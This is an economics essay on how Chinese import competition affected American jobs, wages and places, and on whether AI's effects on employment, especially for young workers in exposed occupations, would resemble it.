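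Zones with many graduates, mostly on the coasts and around large cities, gained the most. The average rise in Chinese imports there reduced total employment by 0.21 percent a year through lost factory jobs and raised it by 0.74 percent a year through new service jobs. In zones with few graduates and a lot of manufacturing, mainly in the Midwest and South, the factory losses were the same size, but service jobs added only 0.29 percent a year. This difference in service jobs accounts for about half of the gap in job growth between the two kinds of zones.

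About 40 percent of the measured loss of manufacturing jobs came from workplaces that stayed open but changed their main activity. Suppose a plant with 200 workers stops making electrical equipment, has it made in China, and keeps 150 people to design, market and distribute it. Statisticians now classify the plant as a service business, so they record 200 lost manufacturing jobs and 150 new service jobs, although the plant employs only 50 fewer people. Nearly all of this switching happened in zones with many graduates, and most of it was in industries such as machinery, computers and electronics.

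That 40 percent of the losses may still have been real. The plant could have laid off 150 machinists and hired 100 designers. Bloom and colleagues had no records of individual workers, so they couldn't tell whether this happened.

Bloom and colleagues also tried to work out why they found new service jobs and Autor and his coauthors didn't. The difference came from choices about data, including which of two official systems to use for classifying industries, whether to measure imports per worker or relative to the size of the market, and which years to study. The estimated gain in service jobs more than tripled when Bloom and colleagues used the single decade from 1997 to 2007 instead of three separate five-year periods starting in 1992. If the result changes this much with the dates, neither side's estimate of service jobs deserves great confidence.

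The two teams disagree less about the people who live in exposed places. In their main results, Bloom and colleagues count jobs by workplace location. When they used surveys that count people by where they live, they too found that residents of exposed zones became less likely to have a job. They suspect that commuters from outside took many of the new jobs, especially in the big coastal cities.

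### Jobs came back, but for other people

Economists need to follow the same people over time to see who got the new jobs. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) does this with employers' records of nearly all private-sector workers in 43 states, linked to census and tax data. The table shows how a zone with exposure one standard deviation above average changed after 2000, compared with an average zone.

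| Relative change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturing jobs, per 100 working-age adults in 2000 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs, per 100 working-age adults in 2000 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs, per 100 working-age adults in 2000 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of current working-age adults with a job (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

Manufacturing employment in exposed places had not recovered by 2019, when the loss equaled about one in seven of the factory jobs they had in 2000. But other jobs grew so fast after 2010 that total employment ended up higher than in less exposed places.

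The number of jobs rose, but the employment rate fell because the population grew faster. For example, if a town grows from 100 adults and 70 jobs to 105 adults and 72 jobs, the share of adults with a job falls from 70 percent to under 69 percent.

More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. These jobs went largely to people who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job. Women, college graduates and American-born Hispanics gained the most. About 62 percent of the net increase in jobs was in the lowest-paid third of the national distribution, and only 6 percent was in the best-paid third.

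Former factory workers took few of these jobs. Only about 14 percent of the fall in manufacturing employment came from workers moving from local factories to other local jobs. Over half came from young people no longer starting out in factories as they once would have. A town can therefore lose much of its manufacturing without mass layoffs, as older workers retire and nobody replaces them.

Relying too heavily on the jobs rebound would be a mistake, because the rebound depends on population growth that the 2021 paper didn't find.

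In that paper, exposed places had fewer immigrants and fewer people aged 25 to 39 than they would otherwise have had, but about as many older residents. The 2021 paper adjusts for each zone's education, immigrant share and earlier population growth, while the main results of the 2025 study adjust only for region and the size of manufacturing. When Autor and colleagues added controls for past growth or age structure, the estimated growth in the working-age population shrank from about 5 percent to 3 percent. The evidence for a fall in the employment rate is stronger because the fall appears in both studies, although by 2019 the 2025 estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

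### What happened to the factory workers

The 2025 study also follows everyone who worked in manufacturing in 2000. By 2010, the share of them with a job was about 1 percentage point lower in a zone with exposure one standard deviation above average than in a zone with average exposure. Most of that gap had closed by 2019.

They did end up in different jobs. For every 100 of them still of working age in 2019, about 1.2 fewer worked in manufacturing in their home zone and 1.6 fewer worked in another zone. About 2.5 more had moved into non-manufacturing jobs in their home zone, often in industries that pay less for the same skills.

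How badly they did depended on what they earned at the start:

- Those in the lowest-paid third nationally had a sharp fall in employment. They also became much less likely to move up into the best-paid third.
- Those in the middle third also lost jobs and chances of promotion, and more of them slipped into the lowest-paid third. Even people who stayed in manufacturing in the same zone were less likely to move up.
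- Those in the best-paid third lost jobs in the first decade, but by 2019 they had almost caught up with similar workers elsewhere.

In an earlier study, from 2014, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Jae Song used Social Security records to follow people who had worked in manufacturing in 1991. Over the next 16 years, workers in heavily exposed industries earned nearly half a year's pay less in total than workers in lightly exposed ones. The losses were again larger for low-paid workers, who tended to move to other factory jobs that were often exposed to import competition too. Better-paid workers changed employers with little loss of earnings.

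Because of this pattern, the China shock increased inequality more than the average losses suggest. An engineer and a machine operator at the same furniture company faced the same competition, but the engineer had skills that other employers wanted.

### Why so few people left

Workers in exposed zones became less likely to take a job somewhere else, although economists had expected people to leave places that lose jobs and so spread the losses thinly across the country. Fewer people also moved in, which reduced local employment by more than the drop in departures raised it.

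People who have just lost a job have less money to pay for a move. Many also rely on family and friends nearby for child care and company. House prices fell in exposed places, which made it cheaper for renters to stay and harder for owners to sell and buy elsewhere. Social Security, Medicare and disability benefits are worth the same in Hickory as in Boston, where living costs are higher.

Workers may also have stayed because they had nowhere better to go. A furniture worker's experience is worth most in another furniture town, and Chinese imports were hitting all of those towns at once. The drop in arrivals fits this explanation, since some of the people who stopped moving into exposed zones may have stayed in other exposed zones. But nobody knows where those people would have come from, and Autor and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation matters most.

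College graduates became more likely both to leave exposed zones and to move into them. The people who stayed were mostly white or Black Americans without degrees, who had also lost the most jobs.

Workers who stayed may also help explain the growth in health care jobs. As former factory workers grow old in the same town, their federal pensions and health insurance bring in money that pays for nurses and home helpers. Autor and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, but it fits the growth they found in both the elderly population and local health care.

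### Germany and Japan

Chinese competition also eliminated factory jobs in exposed parts of Britain, France, Spain, Italy, Norway and Australia. The national totals varied more, depending largely on what each country sold to China and bought from it.

Germany imported many Chinese goods, but it also sold China many cars and machine tools. Regions that made these exports gained jobs, while regions that competed with Chinese imports lost jobs. The United States had much less export growth to offset its losses. Between 2000 and 2012, its manufactured imports from China grew by $292 billion, while its manufactured exports to China grew by only $71 billion.

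In Japan, areas that specialized in industries with fast-growing Chinese imports gained jobs. Many of those imports were components. A Japanese camera maker that buys cheap Chinese casings can cut its prices, sell more cameras and hire more people, whereas a sofa factory in North Carolina gets no such benefit from Chinese sofas. Research on French companies supports this distinction, since employment fell at firms whose own products competed with Chinese imports but not at firms whose suppliers faced that competition.

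Even in Germany, which sold many cars to China, the gains and losses from trade went to different people. Workers in industries that competed with Chinese imports had slower earnings growth than similar workers in other industries.

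## Do local losses tell us what happened to national wages?

Local losses don't tell us what happened to national wages. Comparing places shows how much worse those exposed to Chinese competition did than the rest, but the gap would look the same whether that competition raised or lowered the average American's pay. Economists need a model of the whole economy to estimate the national effect, and current models put it between roughly zero and a 0.2 percent gain in average real income. Their estimates differ much more on how many jobs the country lost and whether those jobs came back. Cheaper goods probably made up for the lost income in most places, but not in the worst-hit ones.

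### The missing intercept

Suppose a furniture town loses 3 percent of its jobs during a surge in imports, while a less exposed town loses 1 percent, a gap of 2 percentage points. The imports' effect on national employment depends on how many jobs the towns would have lost anyway. The table is for two towns that are the same size, make up the whole country and would have lost the same percentage of jobs without the imports.

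| Job growth in both towns without the imports | Effect of imports on the furniture town (points) | Effect on the other town (points) | Effect on the country (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| −1% | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| −2% | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| −3% | 0 | +2 | +1 |

The gap between the towns is 2 points in every row, but the imports reduced the number of jobs in the country by 2 percent in the first row and raised it by 1 percent in the last.

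Imports can affect a town that doesn't compete with them. Its factories may buy cheaper Chinese parts, or the Federal Reserve may respond to factory closures by cutting interest rates, which helps builders everywhere. But the town may also lose lumber sales to furniture makers hurt by imports, or laid-off furniture workers may move there and compete for jobs.

Economists call the national effect the missing intercept. On a graph of places' job growth against their exposure, the slope is how much job growth falls as exposure rises. The intercept is the job growth of a place with no exposure. It combines the effect of imports on everybody with the effects of interest rates, technology and whatever else changed nationally, and no comparison between places can separate these effects.

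Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2018), in *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, point out that economists can't turn local comparisons into a national total without knowing the effect in at least one place. Economists usually assume that a place with no exposure felt no effect. The estimate of 1.5 million factory jobs lost between 1990 and 2007 depends on that assumption. If the second town in the example had no exposure, this assumption would mean choosing the second row of the table.

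National Review's *Learning the Right Lessons from the "China Shock"* (2024) compares such totals with normal turnover. The 1.5 million is about 90,000 jobs a year, and the later, broader estimate for 1999 to 2011 is about 200,000 a year. In a typical month, 5 million American workers leave or lose their jobs, including 350,000 in manufacturing. The comparison helps show how much China could have moved the national unemployment rate. But most of those 5 million people find another job or retire, and their employers usually replace them, whereas the China estimates are of net job losses.

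### Models of the whole economy

Economists estimate the intercept with general equilibrium models, in which each market affects all the others. When a furniture factory closes in such a model, its suppliers sell less, its workers look for other jobs, and wages and prices adjust across the country. Like Hsieh and Ossa, the modelers change only China, usually by raising its productivity enough that American imports grow by as much as the local studies attribute to China. The results depend on the modelers' assumptions about workers moving, unemployment and trade deficits.

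Caliendo and colleagues' model divides the world into 38 countries and the United States into 50 states with 22 industries each. Workers can change industry or state, but switching is hard, so it takes years. In the model, wages adjust freely, and anyone without a job has chosen to stay at home. Households also spend everything they earn, so the model can't explain why Americans borrowed so much from abroad in these years.

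*Slicing the Pie* (Galle, Rodriguez-Clare and Yi, 2023) assumes that nobody leaves their commuting zone and, in the main version of its model, that everyone has a job. People can change industries, but each person is better at some kinds of work than others. A good welder who would make a poor nurse therefore loses a lot when the local metal industry shrinks.

Rodríguez-Clare, Ulate and Vásquez (2020), in *Trade with Nominal Rigidities*, start from a model like that of Caliendo and colleagues and add the fact that employers rarely cut pay in dollars. In their model, manufacturing wages can fall by only about 1 percent a year. If Chinese competition requires an industry's wages to fall by 3 percent, the adjustment takes about three years, and some of the industry's workers are unemployed in the meantime.

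In Kim and colleagues' model of China's currency peg, wages also adjust slowly, but households decide how much to save. Without the peg, the yuan would have risen and limited the export boom. The model has no regions within the United States, so workers move only between industries.

*General Equilibrium Effects in Space* (Adão, Arkolakis and Esposito, 2023) assumes that people can stop working when local wages fall, though nobody moves away in its basic model. It also assumes that businesses are more productive when there are more of them nearby, so local losses can lead to further losses. When a furniture factory closes, for example, the upholstery supplier may close too, and the town's other workshops then have to buy from farther away.

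| Model | Years of the shock | Effect on American jobs | Effect on average real income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caliendo and colleagues | 2000–2007 | 0.55 million fewer in manufacturing, more in services and construction | +0.2% |
| Galle and colleagues | 2000–2007 | None in the main version | About +0.2% |
| Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues | 2001–2007 | Unemployment 1.25 points higher in 2007, back to normal by 2016 | +0.12% |
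| Kim and colleagues | 2000–2012 | 793,000 fewer in manufacturing, unemployment up 1.77 points | +0.16% |
| Adão and colleagues | 1990–2007 | About 3 million fewer in total | Little change (median real wage) |

Most figures in the income column measure well-being more broadly and also count the years of adjustment. These effects are far smaller than the 15 percent wage loss implied by Freeman's figures, but they cover only China's growth. Galle and colleagues and Kim and colleagues also leave out capital, so their models can't test his prediction.

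Several of the results changed between versions. In July 2021, Adão and colleagues estimated a loss of 3.4 to 4.8 million jobs and a fall in average real wages of 2 percent in their simpler model and 0.35 percent in their fuller one. Five months later, they estimated a loss of about 3 million jobs and little change in the median real wage. In a 2022 draft, Rodríguez-Clare and Vasquez reported that rigid wages reduced the national gain by about a quarter. In the version Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues published in 2026, the reduction was about two thirds.

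### Why the job estimates differ so much

The estimates differ partly because they cover different jobs and periods. The 0.55 million in Caliendo and colleagues' model is the long-run loss of jobs in manufacturing alone, equal to 16 percent of the factory jobs the United States lost between 2000 and 2007. Most of the displaced workers in the model eventually find other work, because cheap Chinese materials help other industries grow. Construction, for example, gains about 50,000 jobs. The estimate of 3 million covers all jobs and starts ten years earlier.

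But researchers also disagree about how strongly places react. In 2021, Autor and colleagues compared the models with their own local estimates. They found that the effect of Chinese competition on income per head varied across commuting zones with a standard deviation of 1.22 percentage points. In Galle and colleagues' model, the standard deviation is 0.31 points, about a quarter as much. In Caliendo and colleagues' model it is 0.09 points, but that is across states, and state averages leave out differences between towns in the same state.

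The 1.22 is imprecise because the estimate behind it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. But a fourfold gap is large, and it affects how to read other results, such as Galle and colleagues' finding that some commuting zones lost up to four times as much as the average zone gained. (The figure was five times in their 2021 manuscript, where the zones that lost had 15.9 percent of the population.) The average gain was about 0.2 percent, so the worst loss was a bit under 1 percent. If the model understates differences between places, the actual losses in the worst-hit zones were larger.

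Adão and colleagues argue that a model that gets the local differences wrong can't be trusted on the national total either. The total is the sum of how each place reacts to its own exposure and to the exposure of the places it trades with. A model that makes these reactions too weak will understate both the gaps between places and the national total. Adão and colleagues also found that jobs and wages grew more slowly in zones close to exposed zones. In the July 2021 version of their paper, about half of the job losses came from such spillovers.

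Other economists get different results for spillovers. Autor and colleagues found only weak evidence of them. Ugolini (2026) estimated how easily each of 722 commuting zones trades with the others by rail, road, water and air, and concluded that links between regions make the loss of manufacturing jobs about 60 percent smaller. When factories in exposed places shrink, they buy less from suppliers elsewhere, which spreads the damage, but some of their American customers switch to factories in less exposed regions. Ugolini estimates that the second effect is larger. Because economists disagree about whether spillovers add to the local losses or offset them, we can't safely add up those losses to get a national total.

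Even when a model matches the local differences, that doesn't establish the national total. In Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues' model, the spread of income effects across states is 2.1 points, close to the 1.9 implied by the 2013 study, partly because they chose the wage rigidity and the costs of moving to reproduce that study's findings on unemployment, participation and population. The model's job losses are large at first. In 2007, unemployment is 1.25 percent higher because of China and labor force participation is up to 1.2 percent lower. Together these come to more than 3 million people, about as many as in Adão and colleagues' estimate.

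The two models differ mainly in what happens next. In Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues' model, wages finish adjusting and the extra unemployment is gone by 2016. More people then want to work than before, because cheaper imports have raised what a wage can buy. In Adão and colleagues' model, the losses are permanent. The United States had very low unemployment from 2016 to 2019, which fits the first model, but exposed places still had lower employment rates in 2019, which fits the second. Both can be true if people in exposed places had stopped looking for work and the number of jobs elsewhere had grown.

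### How the national gain can disappear

In Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues' model, the national gain is 0.31 percent without rigid wages, and only two states lose. With rigid wages, temporary unemployment reduces the gain to 0.12 percent, and 20 states lose. These figures assume that the shock ended in 2007. If it continues until 2011, the gain almost disappears. The longer shock is probably more realistic, because it better fits the persistence of local job losses and Chinese imports kept gaining market share until about 2010.

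Kim and colleagues still find a gain of 0.16 percent when the shock lasts until 2012 and unemployment rises more. One likely reason is that they treat all Americans as one family that shares its income, so a laid-off machinist consumes as much as everyone else. Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues assume that people in the same industry and state share only half of their losses. With complete sharing, rigid wages reduce the national gain by 43 percent instead of 60 percent.

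The national effect also depends on policy. Kim and colleagues blame China's currency peg for most of the damage to American jobs, and find that the effects would have been modest if the yuan had floated. The Federal Reserve could have reduced the unemployment by allowing more inflation, since higher prices let real wages fall without cuts in nominal pay. In Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues' model, preventing one percentage point of unemployment for one year would have taken about 1.6 percentage points of extra inflation in total.

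*Lessons from U.S.-China Trade Relations* (Caliendo and Parro, 2022), a review of this research, concludes that trade with China produced an overall gain, with winners and losers, and was not the main cause of the decline in manufacturing jobs. Caliendo and Parro helped build one of the more optimistic models, and later work on rigid wages makes the overall gain look less certain than they suggest. Their conclusion about manufacturing is better supported, because even a loss of 1.5 million jobs to trade with China would be well under half of the total decline.

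### Did cheaper goods make up for the losses?

Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager estimated that consumer prices fall by 1.4 percent when Chinese goods' share of the American market rises by 1 percentage point. Autor and colleagues applied this estimate to the average rise across commuting zones, 0.89 points per decade between 2000 and 2012, and calculated that prices fell by 1.25 percent. A household that spends $60,000 a year would save $750. A similar study of Britain found effects about half as large.

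The saving seems to be spread fairly evenly. Rich and poor Americans spend about the same fraction of their budgets on imports, and the effect on prices was similar across regions. The income losses were much more concentrated.

A saving of 1.25 percent is more than five times the national gain in the models. Both numbers could be right. Imports from China were only about 2 percent of American GDP in 2007, so a saving this large probably includes price cuts by American firms trying to compete. If an American company sells a sofa for $50 less, the buyer gains $50 but the company's owners or workers lose $50, so the country as a whole is no richer.

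Jaravel and Sager's estimate has a missing intercept too. They compared products that faced more Chinese competition with products that faced less. This shows how much cheaper toys became relative to haircuts, but not how much the overall price level fell, since the Federal Reserve may have let other prices rise faster.

Autor and colleagues used the 1.25 percent gain to count the places that were worse off. In 82 of the 722 commuting zones, with 6.3 percent of the population, income per head fell by more than that relative to the national average. If the gain was instead 0.22 percent, like those in the models, 223 zones with 32.8 percent of the population were worse off.

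The lower count measures each zone's loss against the national average, so it is right only if Chinese competition left average income in dollars unchanged. If competition lowered that average by 1 percent, the average net gain after counting cheaper goods was only 0.25 percent, and almost a third of Americans lived in places that lost. So we can be fairly confident that cheaper goods didn't make up for the losses in the worst-hit places, but not about how many places lost overall.

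These figures are also averages for everyone in a zone. A 1.25 percent saving is worth $500 a year to someone who earns and spends $40,000. A worker who loses that job and finds no other is much worse off, even in a zone where the average person came out ahead.

### Comparing occupations exposed to AI

Economists who compare occupations more and less exposed to AI, for example in payroll records, also measure only the difference between the groups. Suppose that after firms adopt AI, pay grows by 4 percentage points less for customer service agents than for plumbers. AI may have lowered the agents' pay by 4 percent and not changed the plumbers'. It may have raised the agents' pay by 1 percent and the plumbers' by 5, because people who save money on other services spend more on their homes. Or it may have lowered the agents' pay by 7 percent and the plumbers' by 3, because laid-off office workers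 retrained as plumbers.

Finding no gap wouldn't be reassuring either. If AI lowered pay by 5 percent in every occupation, a comparison between occupations would show no effect. This is a bigger problem for AI than it was for Chinese imports, which competed mainly with factories. If AI can do some of the work in most occupations, few workers will be unaffected and available for comparison.

Economists could again use a model to fill in the intercept for AI, but they would have less data. Customs records show how many dollars' worth of furniture arrived from China each year, so the modelers at least knew how large the shock was in each industry. Nobody keeps comparable records of how much paid work AI systems do.

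## Would AI hit the same kinds of places and people?

AI would probably hit different people and places. The Americans whose work AI can most easily speed up are better educated, better paid and much more evenly spread across the country than the factory workers who competed with China. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, infers from this that AI will be easier to absorb, but that depends on whether people who lose one white-collar job can find another. The clearest sign of trouble so far is among workers aged 22 to 25. In one large set of payroll records, their employment in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of other young workers. Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused.

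### Who is exposed, and where

The Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock* measures how much Chinese imports grew between 1991 and 2007 as a share of each industry's output, then assigns that figure to every worker in the industry. Exposure was zero for 82 percent of American workers, including everyone outside manufacturing. Another 14 percent had some exposure, but less than 15 percentage points. The remaining 5 percent or so, about 6 million people, worked in industries where imports rose by 15 points or more, such as tires (15), computers (54), toys and sporting goods (70) and footwear (77).

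Nobody has comparable figures for AI, so the think tank used scores that Tyna Eloundou and three coauthors published in 2024. They asked human experts and an early version of GPT-4 whether a language model, perhaps with extra software, could at least halve the time a task takes. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that meet this test. Since nobody knows what share puts a job at risk, the think tank tried several cutoffs. The share of American workers who count as highly exposed is under 1 percent if 90 percent of an occupation's tasks have to qualify, but 27 percent if half is enough.

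| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | Exposed to AI (half of tasks) | Exposed to AI (90% of tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of American workers | About 5% | 27% | Under 1% |
| Share of the group in the best-paid third | About a third | 43% | Nearly two thirds |
| Education | Most have a high school diploma or less | Most have a bachelor's degree or more | Advanced degrees outnumber high school or less by 3 to 1 |

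The workers most exposed to imports were 6 percentage points less likely to have a bachelor's degree than other workers of their time, while AI-exposed workers are 13 to 30 points more likely to have one. The general rise in Americans' schooling since the early 1990s is therefore not the main reason for the difference.

The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average zone's exposure, and the next 40 had 3.2 times. The ten zones most exposed to AI have only about 1.2 times the average exposure, because every city has offices.

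The Economic Innovation Group thinks these differences should make AI less disruptive. The losses from Chinese competition fell mainly on low-paid workers, who lost about 1.2 years' pay over 16 years relative to similar workers in less exposed industries. The best-paid workers were the least likely to be jobless years after the Great Recession. Places with many graduates recovered better, and the places most exposed to AI have more graduates than average. Layoffs and closures eliminate about 30 million American jobs in a normal year, so a few million more, spread thinly, would be much easier to absorb than the same number concentrated in a few factory towns.

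### Does a degree help if AI does graduate work?

Graduates coped well with Chinese competition partly because it didn't affect most graduate jobs. An accountant who lost her job when a furniture maker went bankrupt could work for a hospital instead. If AI does much of the accounting in both places, the hospital will hire fewer accountants too. She will then be in much the same position as a laid-off furniture worker who could only look for work in other furniture towns.

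The Great Recession is better evidence for the think tank's view, because it hit offices as well as factories. But demand for office work recovered afterward, which may not happen with AI.

Economists disagree about whether AI will reduce employment. In a Wall Street Journal survey, five economists expected AI to cause a net loss of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected a gain. The five who expected a loss, including Stanford economist Bharat Chandar, also expected less demand for white-collar work. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar explains that he was thinking of the next 50 years or so, and that he expects people to work less mainly because they will be rich enough not to need a job. But he warns that a slow adjustment could be very disruptive in the meantime.

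Graduates also tend to have more savings and be more willing to move, advantages that AI doesn't remove. But even before AI has done much, the protection a degree gives seems to be weakening. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* notes that higher education no longer protects young workers as well as it used to, whether or not AI is to blame.

Many of the people exposed to AI don't have a degree. On the broad definition, 17 percent of them have a high school diploma or less, which is about 4.6 percent of all American workers. For Chinese imports, exposed workers with that level of schooling made up a little under 3 percent of all workers. Many of those exposed to AI are probably clerks, receptionists and bank tellers. So even if graduates adapt easily, AI could threaten more workers with little schooling than Chinese imports did.

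### Does it help if every region is hit at once?

The ratios of 5.8 and 1.2 compare the most exposed places with the average place, so they don't measure how large the average loss is. For example, if Chinese competition eliminated 0.5 percent of jobs in the average place, it eliminated 2.9 percent in the most exposed places. If AI eliminates 5 percent of jobs in the average place, it will eliminate 6 percent in the most exposed places. The losses from AI would then be much more even, but the average place would lose a larger share of its jobs than the most exposed places lost to Chinese competition.

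The Economic Innovation Group's best argument here is that the Federal Reserve can't cut interest rates for one furniture town, but it can cut them for the whole country. This should help keep total employment up, but it won't restore demand for a particular skill. Lower rates might help a laid-off insurance clerk get a job with a home builder, but that job may pay less.

If AI's effects are spread evenly, workers also have fewer unaffected places to move to. This probably matters less than it seems, since few workers left the places that competed with China.

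In the think tank's worst case, replacing someone who works on a laptop might be as simple as installing an AI agent, and all of the 27 percent might lose their jobs. That is 5.7 times the share of the workforce that faced large import growth. The think tank considers this unlikely because companies would first have to build an enormous number of data centers, and prices of information-processing equipment are already rising at the fastest rate since 1959. It also expects large job losses to come with rapid economic growth, which would raise demand for other workers. If the worst case happened anyway, it says, comparisons with the China shock would be pointless.

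The hardware shortage is a good reason to expect a delay, but companies are spending heavily to end the shortage. The argument about growth is harder to assess because it depends on whether the things people buy with their extra income still take human work to produce.

### Are the exposure scores out of date?

An early version of GPT-4 is a poor guide to what AI can do in 2026. AI systems could solve 4.4 percent of the problems on SWE-Bench, a software engineering test, in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen noted in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They have improved a lot since then. The think tank's 27 percent is therefore likely too low an estimate of the share of people whose work AI can speed up.

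But the score doesn't show whether speeding up a task will raise or lower the number of people needed to do it. If a lawyer can draft a contract in half the time, the price may fall enough for clients to order more than twice as many contracts, and law firms would then need more lawyers. Or clients may order only slightly more, in which case firms would need fewer.

Newer measures are based on what people actually use AI for. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, matches conversations with the AI system Claude to the tasks in each occupation. It also separates conversations in which people hand over a task from those in which they want help with it, a distinction missing from the GPT-4 scores.

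Even a good measure of jobs' exposure can fail to predict what happens to them. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, points out that a prominent study rated about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but ten years later most of those jobs were still growing at a healthy rate.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* is the best-known study of what has happened so far to workers exposed to AI. It uses records from ADP, America's largest payroll company. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to the least exposed ones, after adjusting for whatever affected each firm as a whole. Experienced workers had no such loss, and there was little difference in pay.

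The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026) extends the data to June 2026 and puts the gap at 19 percent. Since November 2022, young workers' employment has fallen by about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has widened. This calculation is simpler than the one behind the 16 percent figure, so the 16 and 19 percent figures aren't directly comparable.

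The results don't depend much on the old GPT-4 scores. With five other sets of scores, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 10 to 13 percent. This suggests the GPT-4 scores still rank occupations reasonably well, even if they understate how much AI can do.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations, not from those workers becoming more likely to leave or lose their jobs. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reports that human resource executives also see AI's effect more in the hiring they avoid. The losses are largest in occupations where people tend to hand tasks over to Claude, while employment is flat or rising in those where people mostly use it for help.

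So far this is a small part of the labor market. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for all occupations.

The effects are less evenly spread across regions than the exposure scores suggest. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, young workers' employment fell by about 21 percent in the West and 13 percent in the Northeast, but only 9 percent in the Midwest and 7 percent in the South. It also fell most in the states that use Claude most. Scores based on what AI could do may therefore be a poor guide to where firms will use it first.

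Some evidence suggests that education protects workers. In occupations with few graduates, the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30.

The China shock also hurt employment more than pay, and fewer young people started out in factories. With AI, many of the missing jobs are in offices. In both cases, most people who already had a job kept it, while new workers found fewer openings.

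Average pay can be misleading when hiring falls, because the remaining workers have more experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed in their jobs and at new hires. Pay grew slightly more slowly for those who stayed in exposed jobs, whatever their age, and young new hires' starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure. But the data cover only base salaries, not bonuses or shares, which are a large part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs. Employers are also slow to cut salaries, so an effect on pay could still come later.

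### Other explanations for the gap

Hiring began to slow at about the time ChatGPT came out, but interest rates had also started rising a few months earlier. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet proposed interest rates as an alternative explanation and called the AI diagnosis flawed in the Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*. The Stanford economists replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect employment in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in jobs exposed to AI.

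Their revised paper tests several explanations by adjusting for other differences between occupations. The table compares employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths.

| Adjustment | Gap for workers aged 22–25 (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (too imprecise to rule out zero) |

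Interest rates make almost no difference here, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity mostly reflects how earlier rate changes affected goods-producing industries, so it may miss effects on offices. In *You’re (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found in government records that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries and states fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired less. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

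Education is harder to deal with. Adjusting for it halves the gap, but we can't tell from the data whether the smaller or the larger number is better. The smaller number is better if graduates' jobs are in trouble for another reason, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic. But if AI replaces graduates because it is good at what universities teach, the larger number is better, because the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

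Occupations exposed to AI also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. Young workers' employment in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, which was over by late 2022, but the other 17 need a different explanation. Fortune (2026) also reports that the decline has sped up. It was 2.8 percent in the year to April 2024 and has been more than 4 percent a year since, whereas a correction after a boom should slow down.

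A bigger problem is that ADP's clients may not be typical. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a broader government survey. In professional services, information and finance, the gap was over 20 points in both. The results differ in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs did well in the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which explains some of the difference. Young people's prospects in office jobs have probably worsened, but 19 percent is likely too high for the economy as a whole.

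### Studies that find no effect, and the latest data

Unemployment among recent graduates hasn't jumped. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the summer of 2026, when they thought AI use might be widespread enough for an effect to appear. They found no significant rise compared with the previous four summers, older graduates, or young people without degrees.

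The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* objects to relying on the unemployment rate and recommends looking at how many people are in the labor force. Fairlie and Wu partly answered this objection by also counting graduates who want a job but aren't searching as unemployed. The broader definition raised the rate by nearly 2 points, but the rate still didn't increase significantly in 2026.

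These findings are compatible with the payroll data. A graduate who can't get a programming job may work in a shop instead and still count as employed. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2 percent. The gap had also opened well before 2026, so a comparison with the four previous summers is less likely to detect it.

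Other studies are harder to reconcile. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes one that used a national household survey and found that unemployment rose less in occupations more exposed to AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) cites another in which more exposed industries gained jobs and pay relative to others, especially for younger and more educated workers. That study compared industries within states, as Tucker did, but got nearly the opposite result.

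Young Americans may also be suffering from a general reluctance to hire. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* describes this as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. Firms are hiring and firing less than they did in 2022, which is hardest on people who don't yet have a job. But a general slowdown doesn't easily explain why young people do so much worse in exposed occupations.

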